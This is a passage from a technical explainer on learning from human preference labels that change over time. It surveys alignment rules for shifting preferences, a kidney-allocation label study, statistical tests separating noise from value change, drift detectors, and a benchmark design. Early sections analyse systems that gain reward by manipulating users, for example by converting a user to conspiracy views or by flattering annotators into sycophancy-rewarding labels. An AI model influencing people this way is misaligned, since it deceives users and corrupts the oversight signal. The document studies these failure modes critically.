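| Notion of alignment | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each moment | rewards the system for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | the person at the end, looking back | ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | can lock in early preferences |
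| Natural shifts reward | the person as they would have become without the AI | gives no credit for helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | the person at each moment, looking only one step ahead | still permits influence that pays off at once |
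| Privileged reward | one version of the person, chosen as correct | somebody has to make the choice |
| ParetoUD | every version the person could become | often permits only inaction |

Current training methods resemble some of these rules. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for language models to final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has flattered or misled them, that affects their judgment. This is another cause of sycophancy, besides annotators' existing leanings, which were enough to produce it in the analysis by Shapira and colleagues.

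Judging everything by the person's initial preferences does not prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial preference pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he is. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, following the same rule means keeping him one. Regular retraining might not change this, because he would express the same preference each time.

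Shortening the system's planning horizon is an imperfect remedy. It removes the incentive for slow influence such as converting Bob, which brings reward only from the third step. But clickbait brings immediate reward and reduces trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead doesn't. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple case with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them, a long enough horizon always makes influence worthwhile if it raises the long-run average reward by any fixed amount.

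These examples and their numbers are invented. They prove that each rule can fail, but they don't measure how often deployed systems meet such cases. The model assumes that the developer knows every reward function the person could have and how the person would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their point, since choosing a rule remains difficult even with perfect knowledge of what people want.

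NS-DPO discounts older labels. Son and colleagues place it between two of these rules because it favours present preferences and then applies them to future users as if they were fixed. If the assistant influences its users, the newest labels are also the ones given after the most exposure to it. Suppose a slight lean in the labels toward detailed answers has led an assistant to give them most of the time, and after a year users have come to expect them. Users' preferences have now changed, and a method that favours recent labels will learn the change faster than one that pools all the labels.

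### Which changes an AI should follow

Three different changes could produce the same lasting fall in the share of concise choices, with identical labels month by month. First, people may have started using the assistant for decisions that they must justify, so they need reasons. Second, the vendor may have made its morning project permanent, so annotators bring the habit of looking for omissions to every comparison. Third, users may have come to expect length because the assistant gives long answers. A developer should follow the first change. The second is systematic error that began on a particular date, because users' preferences have not changed. The third is harder to judge, since users may have found the extra detail helpful or may simply have got used to it.

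A natural test is to ask whether people would stand by the new judgment after resting and after learning what caused it. Judgments changed by reflection or accurate new information normally pass. Those changed by fatigue fail the first half of the test, and those changed by manipulation should fail the second. But a judgment changed by sufficiently thorough influence passes both, since the converted Bob approves of his own conversion. Asking people in advance doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who brings unhealthy patterns of thought to a therapy chatbot and endorses them at the start. A system that may follow only changes the user approves beforehand can't help him.

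The argument for favoring later judgments is that people learn. Someone who has lived with concise answers for a year knows more about them than someone choosing on the first day, and the later person is the one who has to use the system now. Ignoring what people say now because they once said otherwise also treats them as less able to decide for themselves. The argument is weakest where the system, or whoever controls it, gains from the new judgment and could have caused it.

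Earlier judgments have the advantage that the system can't have caused them. They may also express a commitment. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If she made the first request because she expected moments like this, obeying the second would defeat the purpose of the first. But by the same reasoning, the assistant would also refuse someone who had sincerely changed her mind, and neither the order of the requests nor their wording shows whether Alice has.

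A formal model can't settle whether the influence is desirable. Carroll and colleagues show that a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that alignment is underdetermined until somebody decides which of a person's changing preferences should count. In practice, that decision is often made through technical settings such as a discount or a retraining schedule.

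The remaining option is to act only where the old and new judgments agree. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule for this, called ParetoUD. Under it, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. Among the acceptable policies, the rule picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. For the concise-or-detailed choice, an assistant could give a short answer with the reasons below it, which people with either preference would probably rate above no answer. In Bob's case no compromise exists, so only inaction is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases developers may need to reconsider whether to build the system.

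## How to tell noise from value change in human labels

A developer who has decided which changes in people's values an AI system should follow still has to recognise those changes in the labels. This usually requires the same people to judge the same comparison more than once, and ordinary preference datasets rarely contain such repeats. Researchers at Duke University and Carnegie Mellon University repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports how much people's answers varied over about a week, but the researchers could often only guess why.

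### A week of choices about kidneys

Participants completed up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Each session contained 60 comparisons, in which they chose between two hypothetical patients described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, dependent children and past violent crimes. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients randomly reordered each time to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions.

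Participants departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. These rates are lower than the rate at which two of a participant's answers to the same comparison disagree. For example, someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten departs from their usual answer 20 percent of the time, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of their answers disagree, or 36 percent. The measure also makes guessing look more consistent than it is. Someone who tossed a coin at each of six showings would depart from their usual answer only 34 percent of the time on average, because whichever answer came up more often counts as the usual one.

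The researchers also fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's 60 answers in each session, scoring each patient as a weighted sum of the eight features. They had each person's session models predict 10,000 random comparisons and measured how often the predictions agreed, corrected for chance. Agreement tended to fall as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12), with time explaining 1 to 2 percent of the variation in agreement.

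They then divided the participants at the median of each measure.

| | Session models agree more | Session models agree less |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers to repeated comparisons | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 147 people whose answers and models were both stable began with simple models and relied more and more on their most important feature. The 49 with stable answers but changing models started with more complex models and also came to rely more on their most important feature. The 55 with unstable answers but stable models used many features throughout. For the 153 whose answers and models were both unstable, the fitted weights changed a lot from one session to the next.

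AI models predicted this last group worst. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an average error rate 0.16 higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The gap was 0.05 for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, but this model was less accurate than the small networks for every group.

### What noise alone would produce

Two models fitted to 60 noisy answers each will disagree even if the person's values never change. Suppose someone's weights on eight independent features stay the same from day to day, but they would change 18 percent of their answers if asked again. By the standard large-sample formula for this kind of model, the models from two sessions would disagree on about 12 percent of new comparisons. This estimate is rough because the sample is so small, but it shows that the level of disagreement between session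 models means little without a baseline.

The study reports no such baseline. Since the researchers published their data, anyone can build one by simulation:

1. Fit one model to all of a person's answers from every session, so that the weights can't change over time.
2. For each comparison the person saw, draw a synthetic answer with the probability that this model gives.
3. Fit session models to the synthetic answers and repeat the whole analysis, including the division into four groups.
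4. Do this 1,000 times. If the real result lies within the middle 95 percent of the synthetic ones, noise alone could explain it.

The synthetic person has to be as noisy as the real one. If the real person's values changed, a single model fitted to all their answers treats the change as noise, which makes the synthetic person too inconsistent and hides the change. If the model fits chance patterns in the data, the synthetic person is too consistent, and ordinary noise looks like change. The comparisons that appeared twice within a session can check this, because the real and synthetic people should contradict themselves equally often on them.

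Some of the study's results would probably look much the same in the simulation. Noise makes both repeated answers and session models less consistent, which would explain why most people were stable on both measures or unstable on both. Noise also limits prediction, because if someone gives an unusual answer at random 20 percent of the time, even a perfect model of their values will be wrong about those answers.

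The researchers argue that the instability was more than random noise because it was greater on comparisons that a person found difficult and among people whose models used more features. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts more reversals when two options have similar scores. The study also calculates difficulty from each person's fitted weights, which noise shrinks, so all comparisons look difficult for a person whose labels are noisy. Noise can also make a person appear to use features that they ignore.

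The researchers also report that the weights of the 153 least stable people shifted more and more across sessions, with a correlation of 0.74, but this result comes partly from how they defined the measure. It adds up the squared changes from each session to the next, so it can never fall, and noise alone would make it rise. Comparing the first session's weights with those of each later session would be more informative. The distance between them stays about the same when there is only noise around fixed values, and grows when the values change steadily.

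The decline in agreement over time is harder to explain by independent noise, because with such noise, sessions eight days apart would agree as well as sessions two days apart. But the longest gaps come mostly from the 132 people who completed all five sessions, so an analyst should compare short and long gaps within the same person.

Prediction errors also grew with time. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the 153 least stable people increased significantly in three of four cases. The increase was small, no more than about four percentage points between the 10th and the 240th later comparison, according to the study's regression for models trained on the first session. Changing values would cause this, but so would growing carelessness. Training a model on the last session and testing it on earlier ones could separate the two explanations.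 If values change steadily, the model should do worse on the first session than on the fourth. If people only become careless, it should do better on the first, because those answers are less noisy.

### Disagreement at different time gaps

Suppose people have a fixed favourite in each comparison and reverse it by accident 10 percent of the time. Two answers disagree when exactly one of them is reversed, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent. This is true whether the second answer comes ten minutes or ten months after the first. Now suppose that 10 percent of the favourites have changed in between. Answers about an unchanged favourite still disagree 18 percent of the time, but answers about a changed one disagree 82 percent of the time. The total is

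0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.244.

An analyst can also work backwards from disagreement to change. If D₀ is the disagreement within a session and D the disagreement across a longer gap, the share of favourites that have changed is

(D − D₀) / (1 − 2D₀).

In the example, this is 0.064/0.64, or 10 percent. The analyst doesn't need to know the flip rate, because the repeats within a session already reflect it.

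Psychologists who study choices between gambles have developed this reasoning as "true and error" theory. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) describes the theory as assuming that a person's true preference stays the same within a block of trials but may differ between blocks. Contradictory choices within a block are therefore errors. *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* identifies a further assumption, that the error rate doesn't depend on the true preference. It tests violations of both assumptions in 59 simulated datasets and concludes that the analysis is robust to some of these violations.

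The method also works when people have weak preferences rather than fixed favourites. If someone chooses the concise answer with probability q in one session and q′ in another, then

disagreement between sessions − average disagreement within them = (q − q′)².

The squared term makes small changes very hard to see. A fall from 0.8 to 0.44, as in the earlier example of value change, adds 13 percentage points of disagreement, while a fall to 0.74 adds less than half a percentage point.

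Memory can make the test show a change that didn't happen. If participants recognise a tenth of the repeats within a session and copy their earlier answer, disagreement within the session drops from 18 to 16.2 percent. The formula then gives an estimate that nearly 3 percent of favourites changed over the longer gap, although none did. The random reordering in the kidney study matters because it can make repeats harder to recognise.

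Correlated noise also raises disagreement as the gap grows, because the same mood can affect two answers given in one afternoon but not two given in different weeks. This rise stops once the gap is much longer than a mood lasts, whereas continuing value change keeps raising disagreement. The table gives a made-up example in which the flip rate is 10 percent throughout. In the third column, moods temporarily reverse some favourites, and the moods' influence halves every two days. In the last column, a tenth of favourites change each month.

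| Gap between answers | Independent errors only | With passing moods | With continuing value change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 2 days | 18.0% | 21.2% | 18.5% |
| 8 days | 18.0% | 24.0% | 19.8% |
| 30 days | 18.0% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| 180 days | 18.0% | 24.4% | 41.6% |

A single retest after 30 days would give the same result for moods and for value change. An analyst needs at least one much shorter gap and one much longer gap to tell them apart. The kidney study's five sessions covered a little over eight days, so even a clear rise in disagreement could have come from moods that last a few days.

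The kidney data would support part of this test. The 404 participants completed about 1,660 sessions, which gives roughly 10,000 pairs of answers to the same comparison within a session, before exclusions. The published measure of response stability combines these pairs with repeats from different sessions. Separating the two would show how much of the 6 to 20 percent was present within a session of about 22 minutes and how much appeared only after days.

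If values changed on a single date, the average for each gap can hide the change, so it is better to compare every session with every other. Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, counts the reversals between each pair of repetitions and calculates how much those counts vary. For example, someone might answer the same ten comparisons in four sessions and change their mind about several of them halfway through. The first two sessions might differ on two answers, as might the last two, while each early session differs from each late one on six. The average is 4.7 reversals. Independent errors could produce the same average, but the six counts would then all tend to be close to it. Other researchers have disputed how often this test gives a false alarm, so it would be sensible to check this by simulation before relying on it.

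### Whether people switch in both directions

Noise around a stable preference should produce about as many switches in one direction as in the other, even when the preference is lopsided. If people choose the concise answer over the detailed one with probability 0.8 each time, the chance that they choose concise and then detailed is 0.8 × 0.2, and the chance of the opposite order is 0.2 × 0.8. If the probability of choosing concise changes from q to q′ between the two choices, the first chance minus the second is q − q′.

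Suppose annotators judge 200 comparisons twice, six months apart, and 44 answers change. Thirty-two go from concise to detailed and 12 go from detailed to concise. The share of concise choices has fallen by (32 − 12)/200, or 10 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, ignores the 156 answers that stayed the same and calculates

(32 − 12)² / (32 + 12) = 9.1.

If both directions were equally likely and the switches were independent, a result this large would occur about 3 times in 1,000.

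Switches by the same annotator may not be independent. If one person accounts for 20 of the 32 switches towards detail, the others split 12 to 12 and show no general change. The Kish design effect gives a rough correction. With ten annotators who each contribute 4.4 switches and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's switches, the design effect is 1 + 3.4 × 0.2 = 1.68. Dividing the test statistic of 9.1 by 1.68 gives 5.4, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, the probability is nearly 7 percent. A simpler approach is to treat each annotator as one observation and count how many moved mainly towards detail. If each were equally likely to move either way, nine or more of ten would move in the same direction about 2 percent of the time.

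More annotators don't help if they all share the conditions of the second session. In the earlier example, a vendor's medical project made everyone favour detailed answers in August. If annotators were tested in July and again in August, almost all of them would shift strongly towards detail, and any version of the test would detect it. The result would be real, but it would only show that the two sessions differed.

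The choice of which comparisons to repeat can also make noise look like a shift in preference. A developer might recheck only the comparisons that the concise answer won, perhaps because those wins looked surprising. If the probability of choosing the concise answer is still 0.8, a fifth of these labels would switch to the detailed answer, and none could switch the other way. The repeats should therefore be a random sample, or a set chosen before anyone has seen the first labels.

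The direction test can also miss real change. If half the annotators come to prefer detail and the other half brevity, their switches cancel out, although disagreement between the two sessions rises. An analyst should look at both direction and disagreement, and check direction separately for different groups of people and kinds of question.

### Return visits and fixed comparisons

The developer can find out whether a shift was temporary by asking the same people the same questions again after the suspected cause has gone. If September's answers match July's as closely as repeated answers within a session match each other, the August shift didn't last. Psychologists have used many more sessions. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) presented each choice twice in each of 30 sessions and estimated a separate error rate for every choice and person. That would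 be expensive for a whole labelling workforce, but a developer could do it with a small panel.

The comparisons should stay the same too. In ordinary labelling, the responses come from newer models each month, so a concise response in December may be better or worse than a concise one in January. The developer can set aside some response pairs and mix a few into each month's work without marking them. If people's choices on these pairs change, new responses can't be the cause.

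Smaller changes take more labels to detect. Detecting a fall in the concise share from 0.80 to 0.44, with an 80 percent chance of success at the usual 5 percent significance level, takes about 25 independent labels on each occasion. Detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 takes about 770. Fixed comparisons can also become less reliable over time, because people may start to recognise them and an answer about a software package may become wrong when the software changes. Replacing a few at a time, while the old and new ones overlap, keeps the series comparable.

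Ordinary labels must be corrected for changes in the mix of tasks. Suppose people choose the concise answer for 90 percent of coding questions and 40 percent of medical ones. If the mix goes from 80 percent coding to an even split, the overall share of concise choices falls from 80 to 65 percent, although nobody's preference has changed. Calculating the share within each topic and combining the topics in fixed proportions corrects for this.

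Prati and de Faria (2026) demonstrate the same problem in monitoring a classifier in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. They simulated a classifier that was right 85 percent of the time on both positive and negative cases, then reduced the share of positive cases from 50 to 5 percent. The F1 score, a common summary of performance, fell from 0.85 to 0.36, although accuracy within each class changed by less than one percentage point. They recommend keeping a separate running average for each class and updating it only when a case of that class arrives. A developer could similarly keep one for each topic.

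Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, point out that unlabeled data can reveal a change in the inputs, but not a change in the right answer for the same inputs. A developer who monitors only requests therefore won't notice if users ask the same questions but now want different answers. To find out, the developer has to ask people to judge answers again.

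Annotator turnover can look like a change of mind. If newcomers replace half the annotators and choose the concise answer 50 percent of the time, while those who stay still choose it 80 percent of the time, the overall share falls to 65 percent. Looking only at people who worked in both periods shows that none of them changed. But people who stay may differ from people who leave, so their results may not describe the whole group. In the kidney study, 1,227 participants passed the attention checks, but only 404 of them completed three sessions and 132 completed five.

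A new labelling rubric needs an overlap period of a few weeks, during which a random half of annotators keep the old rubric and everyone judges the same fixed comparisons. Suppose the share of labels favouring the concise response was 0.80 before the change, and is now 0.79 under the old rubric and 0.70 under the new one. Then nine of the ten points come from the rubric. Without the overlap, the developer could not separate the rubric's effect from a change in preference. The same design works for a new interface, where the layout alone can move labels by several points.

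To check whether conditions at a single vendor caused the change, the developer can also send the fixed comparisons to a second vendor. If the second vendor's annotators still choose the concise answer 80 percent of the time in August, the cause probably lies with the first vendor. If both shares fall, the cause is something the two workforces share, which could be a real change in what people want or a piece of software they both use.

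### Setting the threshold for an alarm

A developer who receives labels continuously may want an automatic warning when they change. Statisticians and computer scientists have built many detectors for this. Some add up small deviations from the average until the total reaches a limit, while others compare a window of recent data with an older one. Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017), in *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, list the ability to tell change from noise among the requirements for any adaptive system.

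Their own detector tracks how often a model's predictions are right over the latest n cases, with more weight on newer ones. It raises an alarm when this average falls below its previous best by more than

√( (v₁² + … + vₙ²) · ln(1/δ) / 2 ),

where the v's are the weights, scaled to add up to 1, and δ sets how rarely chance should trigger a single check. With equal weights and δ at one in a million, the allowed fall is 26 percentage points for a window of 100 labels and 8 points for a window of 1,000.

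This threshold assumes independent observations. In the earlier example of correlated noise, the concise answer's share was 0.9 in some months and 0.7 in others, although the target didn't change. A reward model that always predicts the concise answer would be right at the same rates. With a window of 1,000 labels, the detector would raise an alarm the first time a low month followed a high one, because a 20-point fall is far more than independent errors could produce.

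Repeated checking causes more false alarms. If a developer tests for a change every month at the 5 percent level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 percent. When Prati and de Faria repeatedly checked streams of simulated data that contained no change, a standard threshold for each check led to a false alarm in 8 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the settings. They raised the threshold until only 5 percent of runs gave a false alarm.

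They then tested such thresholds on real data. They trained one classifier on early records of an electricity market and another on airline delays, and kept both fixed. They set the thresholds using later records drawn in random order. On records in their original order, with no change added, the detectors raised an alarm in 68 to 99 percent of runs. When they instead set the thresholds on data in the original order, the false alarms disappeared, but so did almost all the ability to detect a deliberately added change.

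Correlation between neighbouring records explains part of this. In the electricity data, it made the variance of one of the monitored averages about 21 times as large as it would be if the records were independent. A formula based only on the correlation between immediate neighbours gave a factor of only about 5, because it missed correlations that fade slowly. Adjusting the detector for the full increase in variance reduced the alarm rate on the electricity data from 99 percent to between 22 and 25 percent, but it also reduced the detection rate for the added change from over 90 percent to between 9 and 29 percent.

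Some of the "false" alarms may have been correct, since electricity markets and air traffic do change over time. Prati and de Faria say their experiment can't separate this from the effects of correlation. Their data contain no human preferences, so the percentages don't apply to human labelling, but the cause of the problem does. Shuffling labels breaks the correlation that a shared mood, deadline or misread instruction creates between neighbouring labels, so a threshold set on shuffled labels allows only for independent errors.

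It is better to shuffle whole sessions, weeks or months and keep the order within each one. This preserves the short-term correlation but leaves far fewer units to compare. With twelve months of labels, the latest month has the lowest share one time in twelve, or 8 percent of the time, even if nothing has changed. One unusual month therefore can't be significant at the 5 percent level, however many labels it contains. The latest three months would be the three lowest by chance only 1 time in 220, assuming that conditions in different months are unrelated, so waiting two more months can provide the missing evidence.

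### When the labels cannot settle the cause

A lasting change that passes all these tests might still not be a change in values. Suppose again that the concise share has fallen permanently from 0.8 to 0.44. This could be because people now need reasons, or because a permanent morning project has made annotators look for omissions out of habit. In both cases, disagreement with older answers is higher, most switches go towards detail, and the same annotators show the shift on the same fixed comparisons every month.

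No statistical method can tell noise from value change using such labels alone, because each recorded choice is equally likely in both cases. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of 0.44 more precise, but the developer would still need a different kind of evidence to find its cause.

One option is to change the conditions that might cause an error. The vendor could excuse a random half of its annotators from the morning project for a month. If their concise share returns to about 0.8 while the other half stays at 0.44, the project caused the shift. If both halves stay at 0.44, the project could still be the cause, because the habit could outlast it. The experiment can test only the causes that somebody has thought of.

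Developers can also ask annotators for their reasons. "I would have to explain this to my manager" suggests a new need, while "it left something out" suggests the habit if the question needed no more detail. The kidney researchers call for more data of this kind because they couldn't tell from choices alone why people had changed. They noticed that many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired and taking shortcuts, or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore a change caused by tiredness, but might want to follow one that came from clearer priorities.

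However, people's accounts of their own choices are imperfect evidence. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and the researchers compared these ratings with the fitted models. The ratings matched the models least well for the people who gave the steadiest answers. These people reported using more features than their choices seemed to reflect, although the difference between groups was only borderline significant. When participants ranked the features instead of rating them, the groups matched their models about equally well.

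A developer can also show annotators their own conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. It is best not to say which answer is older, since people may favour the recent one to seem consistent. If annotators who are rested and have plenty of time endorse 28 of the 32 switches towards detail, fatigue is unlikely to explain the switches. But if the habit of looking for omissions has changed how they read, the same habit may lead them to endorse those choices.

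Combining these approaches gives stronger evidence than any of them alone. For example, in the kidney study, a random half of participants could have judged 20 comparisons per session instead of 60 and explained a few of their choices. If people in the short sessions also came to rely on fewer features, and could say why the others no longer mattered, tiredness would be a poor explanation. If people came to rely on fewer features only in the long sessions, and went back to weighing all the features when given time to reconsider, a system trained on the later answers would have learned a shortcut.

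## How to test a training method with injected noise and injected value change

In a controlled test, the researcher creates the labels and so knows which are errors and which express a new preference. Most of the experiments described so far injected only errors or only new preferences, so a method could do well by resisting every change in the first case or following every change in the second.

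### Six versions of the same labels

Suppose a researcher prepares 30,000 pairs of answers, each a concise and a detailed answer with the same content. The pairs come in equal numbers from three kinds of request, with 300 pairs in each of 100 time steps. Simulated annotators choose the concise answer with probability 0.9 for definitions, 0.7 for how-to questions, and 0.5 for advice, where they don't care about length. Drawing one label per pair from these probabilities gives the clean version. The researcher then makes five copies and changes 20 percent of the labels in each, so that differences between the copies come from how the changes are arranged, not how many there are.

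The last three columns show the expected share of labels for the concise answer over the whole period.

| Version | What the researcher changes | Definitions | How-to | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | nothing | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Independent flips | reverses each label with probability 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Item-dependent flips | reverses 5% of labels on definitions, 20% on how-to questions, 35% on advice | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
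| Flips in time blocks | reverses every label in steps 21–25, 41–45, 61–65 and 81–85 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Constant lean | turns 29% of the labels for concise answers into labels for detailed ones | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| True reversal | reverses every label from step 81 on | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

In the time-block version, the target stays fixed, so every reversed label is an error. In the true reversal, the target changes at step 81, to 0.1 for definitions and 0.3 for how-to questions, so the later labels are correct.

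Independent flips, time blocks and the true reversal produce the same overall shares, just as a late reversal and a 33 percent flip rate both gave 0.602 in the earlier example. A method that shuffles the labels and ignores their dates should therefore learn roughly the same thing from all three. If its accuracy against the old target differs by four points across the three, a four-point difference between two methods could also be due to chance.

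The independent flips and the lean change the same number of labels, but the lean shifts the average concise share further. Independent flips partly cancel out, so the average falls only from 0.70 to 0.62. The lean's changes all go the same way, so the average falls to 0.50. A second version of the lean that changes only 8 percent of the labels would match the independent flips in average share. If it still does more harm than they do, the size of the shift in the average can't be the reason.

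The item-dependent flips in the table are milder than the independent ones because more than half of them concern advice, where reversals have no effect on average. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) used a similar scheme, flipping labels more often when a reward model gave the two answers similar scores, and reports excellent results for its own methods. Those results are weak evidence about errors on clear comparisons, such as those made by annotators who don't know enough to spot a wrong answer. A thorough test would also include a condition with most of the flips on definitions.

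The strength of item-dependent noise has to be set separately for each dataset. Im and Li searched for the setting that brought the average flip probability within 0.001 of the target rate. For a target of 20 percent, the setting was 3.7 for statements about removing safety precautions and 20.3 for statements about unusual bargains. A setting of 3.7 would have flipped fewer than 5 percent of the labels in the second dataset.

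An injected bias has to favour a type of answer rather than a position on the screen. Nishimori and colleagues prove that when the better answer is equally likely to be in either position, errors that favour one position have the same effect on the expected loss as uniform random flips. For example, if annotators never err when the better answer comes first and err 40 percent of the time when it comes second, the expected loss is the same as if 20 percent of labels were flipped at random.

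The answers in each pair must also differ in the value meant to change. *Value Drifts* (2025), which traces how training changes models' stances on topics such as climate change, found only small differences in stance between the paired answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. If a researcher injected a reversal of such a value into those datasets, a method would have little to learn from, so its failure to follow the change would prove little. *Value Drifts* also introduces a synthetic dataset whose pairs take clearly different stances.

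Finally, every method should train on the same altered labels, so that none gets an easier set of errors by luck. *PLC-DPO* (2026) and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) use the same random flips for every method they compare.

### What to measure

The researcher scores each trained system against the old target, against the new target, and on advice requests, where both targets are neutral.

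Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the target's favoured answer higher. The researcher should take the favoured answer from the target's probabilities, not from randomly drawn labels. Even in clean labels, the concise answer wins only 90 percent of comparisons on definitions and 70 percent on how-to questions, so a perfect model scored against them would appear 80 percent accurate.

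The old and new targets are exact opposites on these two kinds of request, so a model's accuracies against them always add up to 100 percent. Reversing only the how-to preference is more informative, because it shows whether a method that follows the change also keeps the preferences that stayed the same. If this reversal starts at step 41, it again changes 20 percent of all labels (60 percent of a third).

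Calibration is the match between predicted and actual probabilities. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which groups predictions, compares each group's average prediction with the actual rate, and averages the gaps. A reward model trained on independent flips predicts 0.74 for definitions and 0.62 for how-to questions, which is 16 and 8 percentage points too low. Those predictions would look perfect against test labels with the same flips, and a model that had recovered the true 0.9 for definitions would look overconfident.

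*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows this with pictures of animals and vehicles. Each picture has a reference label and labels from three other people. When the researchers adjusted a model's probabilities to fit the three people's answers, its calibration improved against those answers but got worse against the reference labels. Adjusting the probabilities in a way that accounted for estimated error rates had the opposite effect. The estimates assume that people err independently. The researchers could not verify this assumption, and it would be false if the people shared a bias.

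The policy's win rate is the share of requests for which an independent judge prefers its answer to the starting policy's. The test needs a judge because the simulated target depends only on length, so a policy could satisfy it with short, wrong answers. Reward accuracy cannot replace the win rate. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), adding label noise slightly raised one method's test accuracy, while its win rate tended to fall.

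The judge should be separate from the models that supply the labels or the training reward. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) tested assistants that remember their users' preferences. It gave the judge each user's true preference but withheld it from most of the systems tested. The judge agreed with human raters 87.4 percent of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 91.2 percent of the time. If every disagreement were an independent mistake by the judge, a true win rate of 70 percent would appear as 65 percent.

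A judge biased towards long answers would also reward a policy for learning the annotators' lean towards length, so the researcher should use a word count to measure how often the policy gives detailed answers to advice requests. If the starting policy gives detailed answers half the time, the lean in the table raises this to 64 percent at λ = 1 and to more than 99 percent at λ = 0.1, where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting policy.

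Because of this sensitivity, the researcher should repeat the test at several strengths of optimisation, such as λ = 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The researcher should also try altering 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the labels, adding blocks or moving the reversal earlier as the rate rises. The clean version and five altered versions at four rates make 21 sets of labels. With three values of λ and five random seeds, each method requires training 315 policies, so it makes sense to use a small language model and repeat only the most important comparisons on a larger one.

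Several seeds are necessary because training results vary by chance. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports win rates of 34.5 ± 0.7 percent for its method and 31.4 ± 1.4 percent for a rival method over three seeds. If the figure after each ± is a standard deviation, two runs of the rival could easily differ by two points, and a one-point lead in a single run would be weak evidence that one method is better.

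### What would count as passing

To pass, a method must keep the old preference through the time blocks and adopt the new one after the true reversal. The last block ended 15 steps before step 100, so a score at step 100 alone can't show that the method did both. The researcher also has to evaluate models trained on the labels available at earlier steps.

The table shows what four simple methods would learn about definitions if the reward model exactly matched the average of the labels it used. Discounting works as it does in non-stationary DPO.

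| Labels used | Concise share at step 85, time blocks (target 0.90) | Concise share at step 100, true reversal (target 0.10) | Steps after the reversal until detailed answers score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, weighted equally | 0.71 | 0.74 | more than 20 |
| Latest 20 steps | 0.70 | 0.10 | 11 |
| All, discounted by 10% per step | 0.53 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Latest 5 steps | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3 |

Equal weighting fails on the reversal, and using only the latest five steps fails on the blocks. The other two methods pass, though discounting passes only narrowly.

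The labels in steps 81 to 85 follow the same pattern in both versions. A method that switches within five steps of a true reversal will therefore also switch during the block of wrong labels, unless it has learned from earlier blocks to expect short swings. A pass mark that required a switch this fast would favour methods that follow errors.

Researchers who test change detectors already measure delay and false alarms. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, count an alarm as a true detection if it comes within a set time after a real change. Further alarms in that time are repeats, which they don't penalise, and all others are false. They combine the results into one score:

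detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate) × (1 − average delay / longest allowed delay).

The detection rate is the share of real changes that the detector catches. The false alarm rate is the share of alarms that are false, leaving out repeats.

A training method raises an alarm when it switches from favouring concise answers to favouring detailed ones. Over five seeds, the 20-step method follows all five reversals after 11 steps and never switches in a block. With a longest allowed delay of 20 steps, it scores 1 × 1 × 0.45 = 0.45. The five-step method follows the reversals after 3 steps but also switches in all 20 blocks, so 20 of its 25 switches are false and it scores 1 × 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17. If the longest allowed delay were 12 steps, the scores would be 0.08 and 0.15, and the five-step method would rank higher. Reports should therefore show the three components beside any combined score.

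Iovine and colleagues also found that a detector's ranking depends on the model it monitors. One detector was the best of three with one classifier and the worst with another, which is a reason to compare training methods on the same base model. Detectors generally did worse on gradual changes, so it would be useful to add a version of the test in which the reversal proceeds evenly from step 71 to step 90. This version would also alter 20 percent of the labels.

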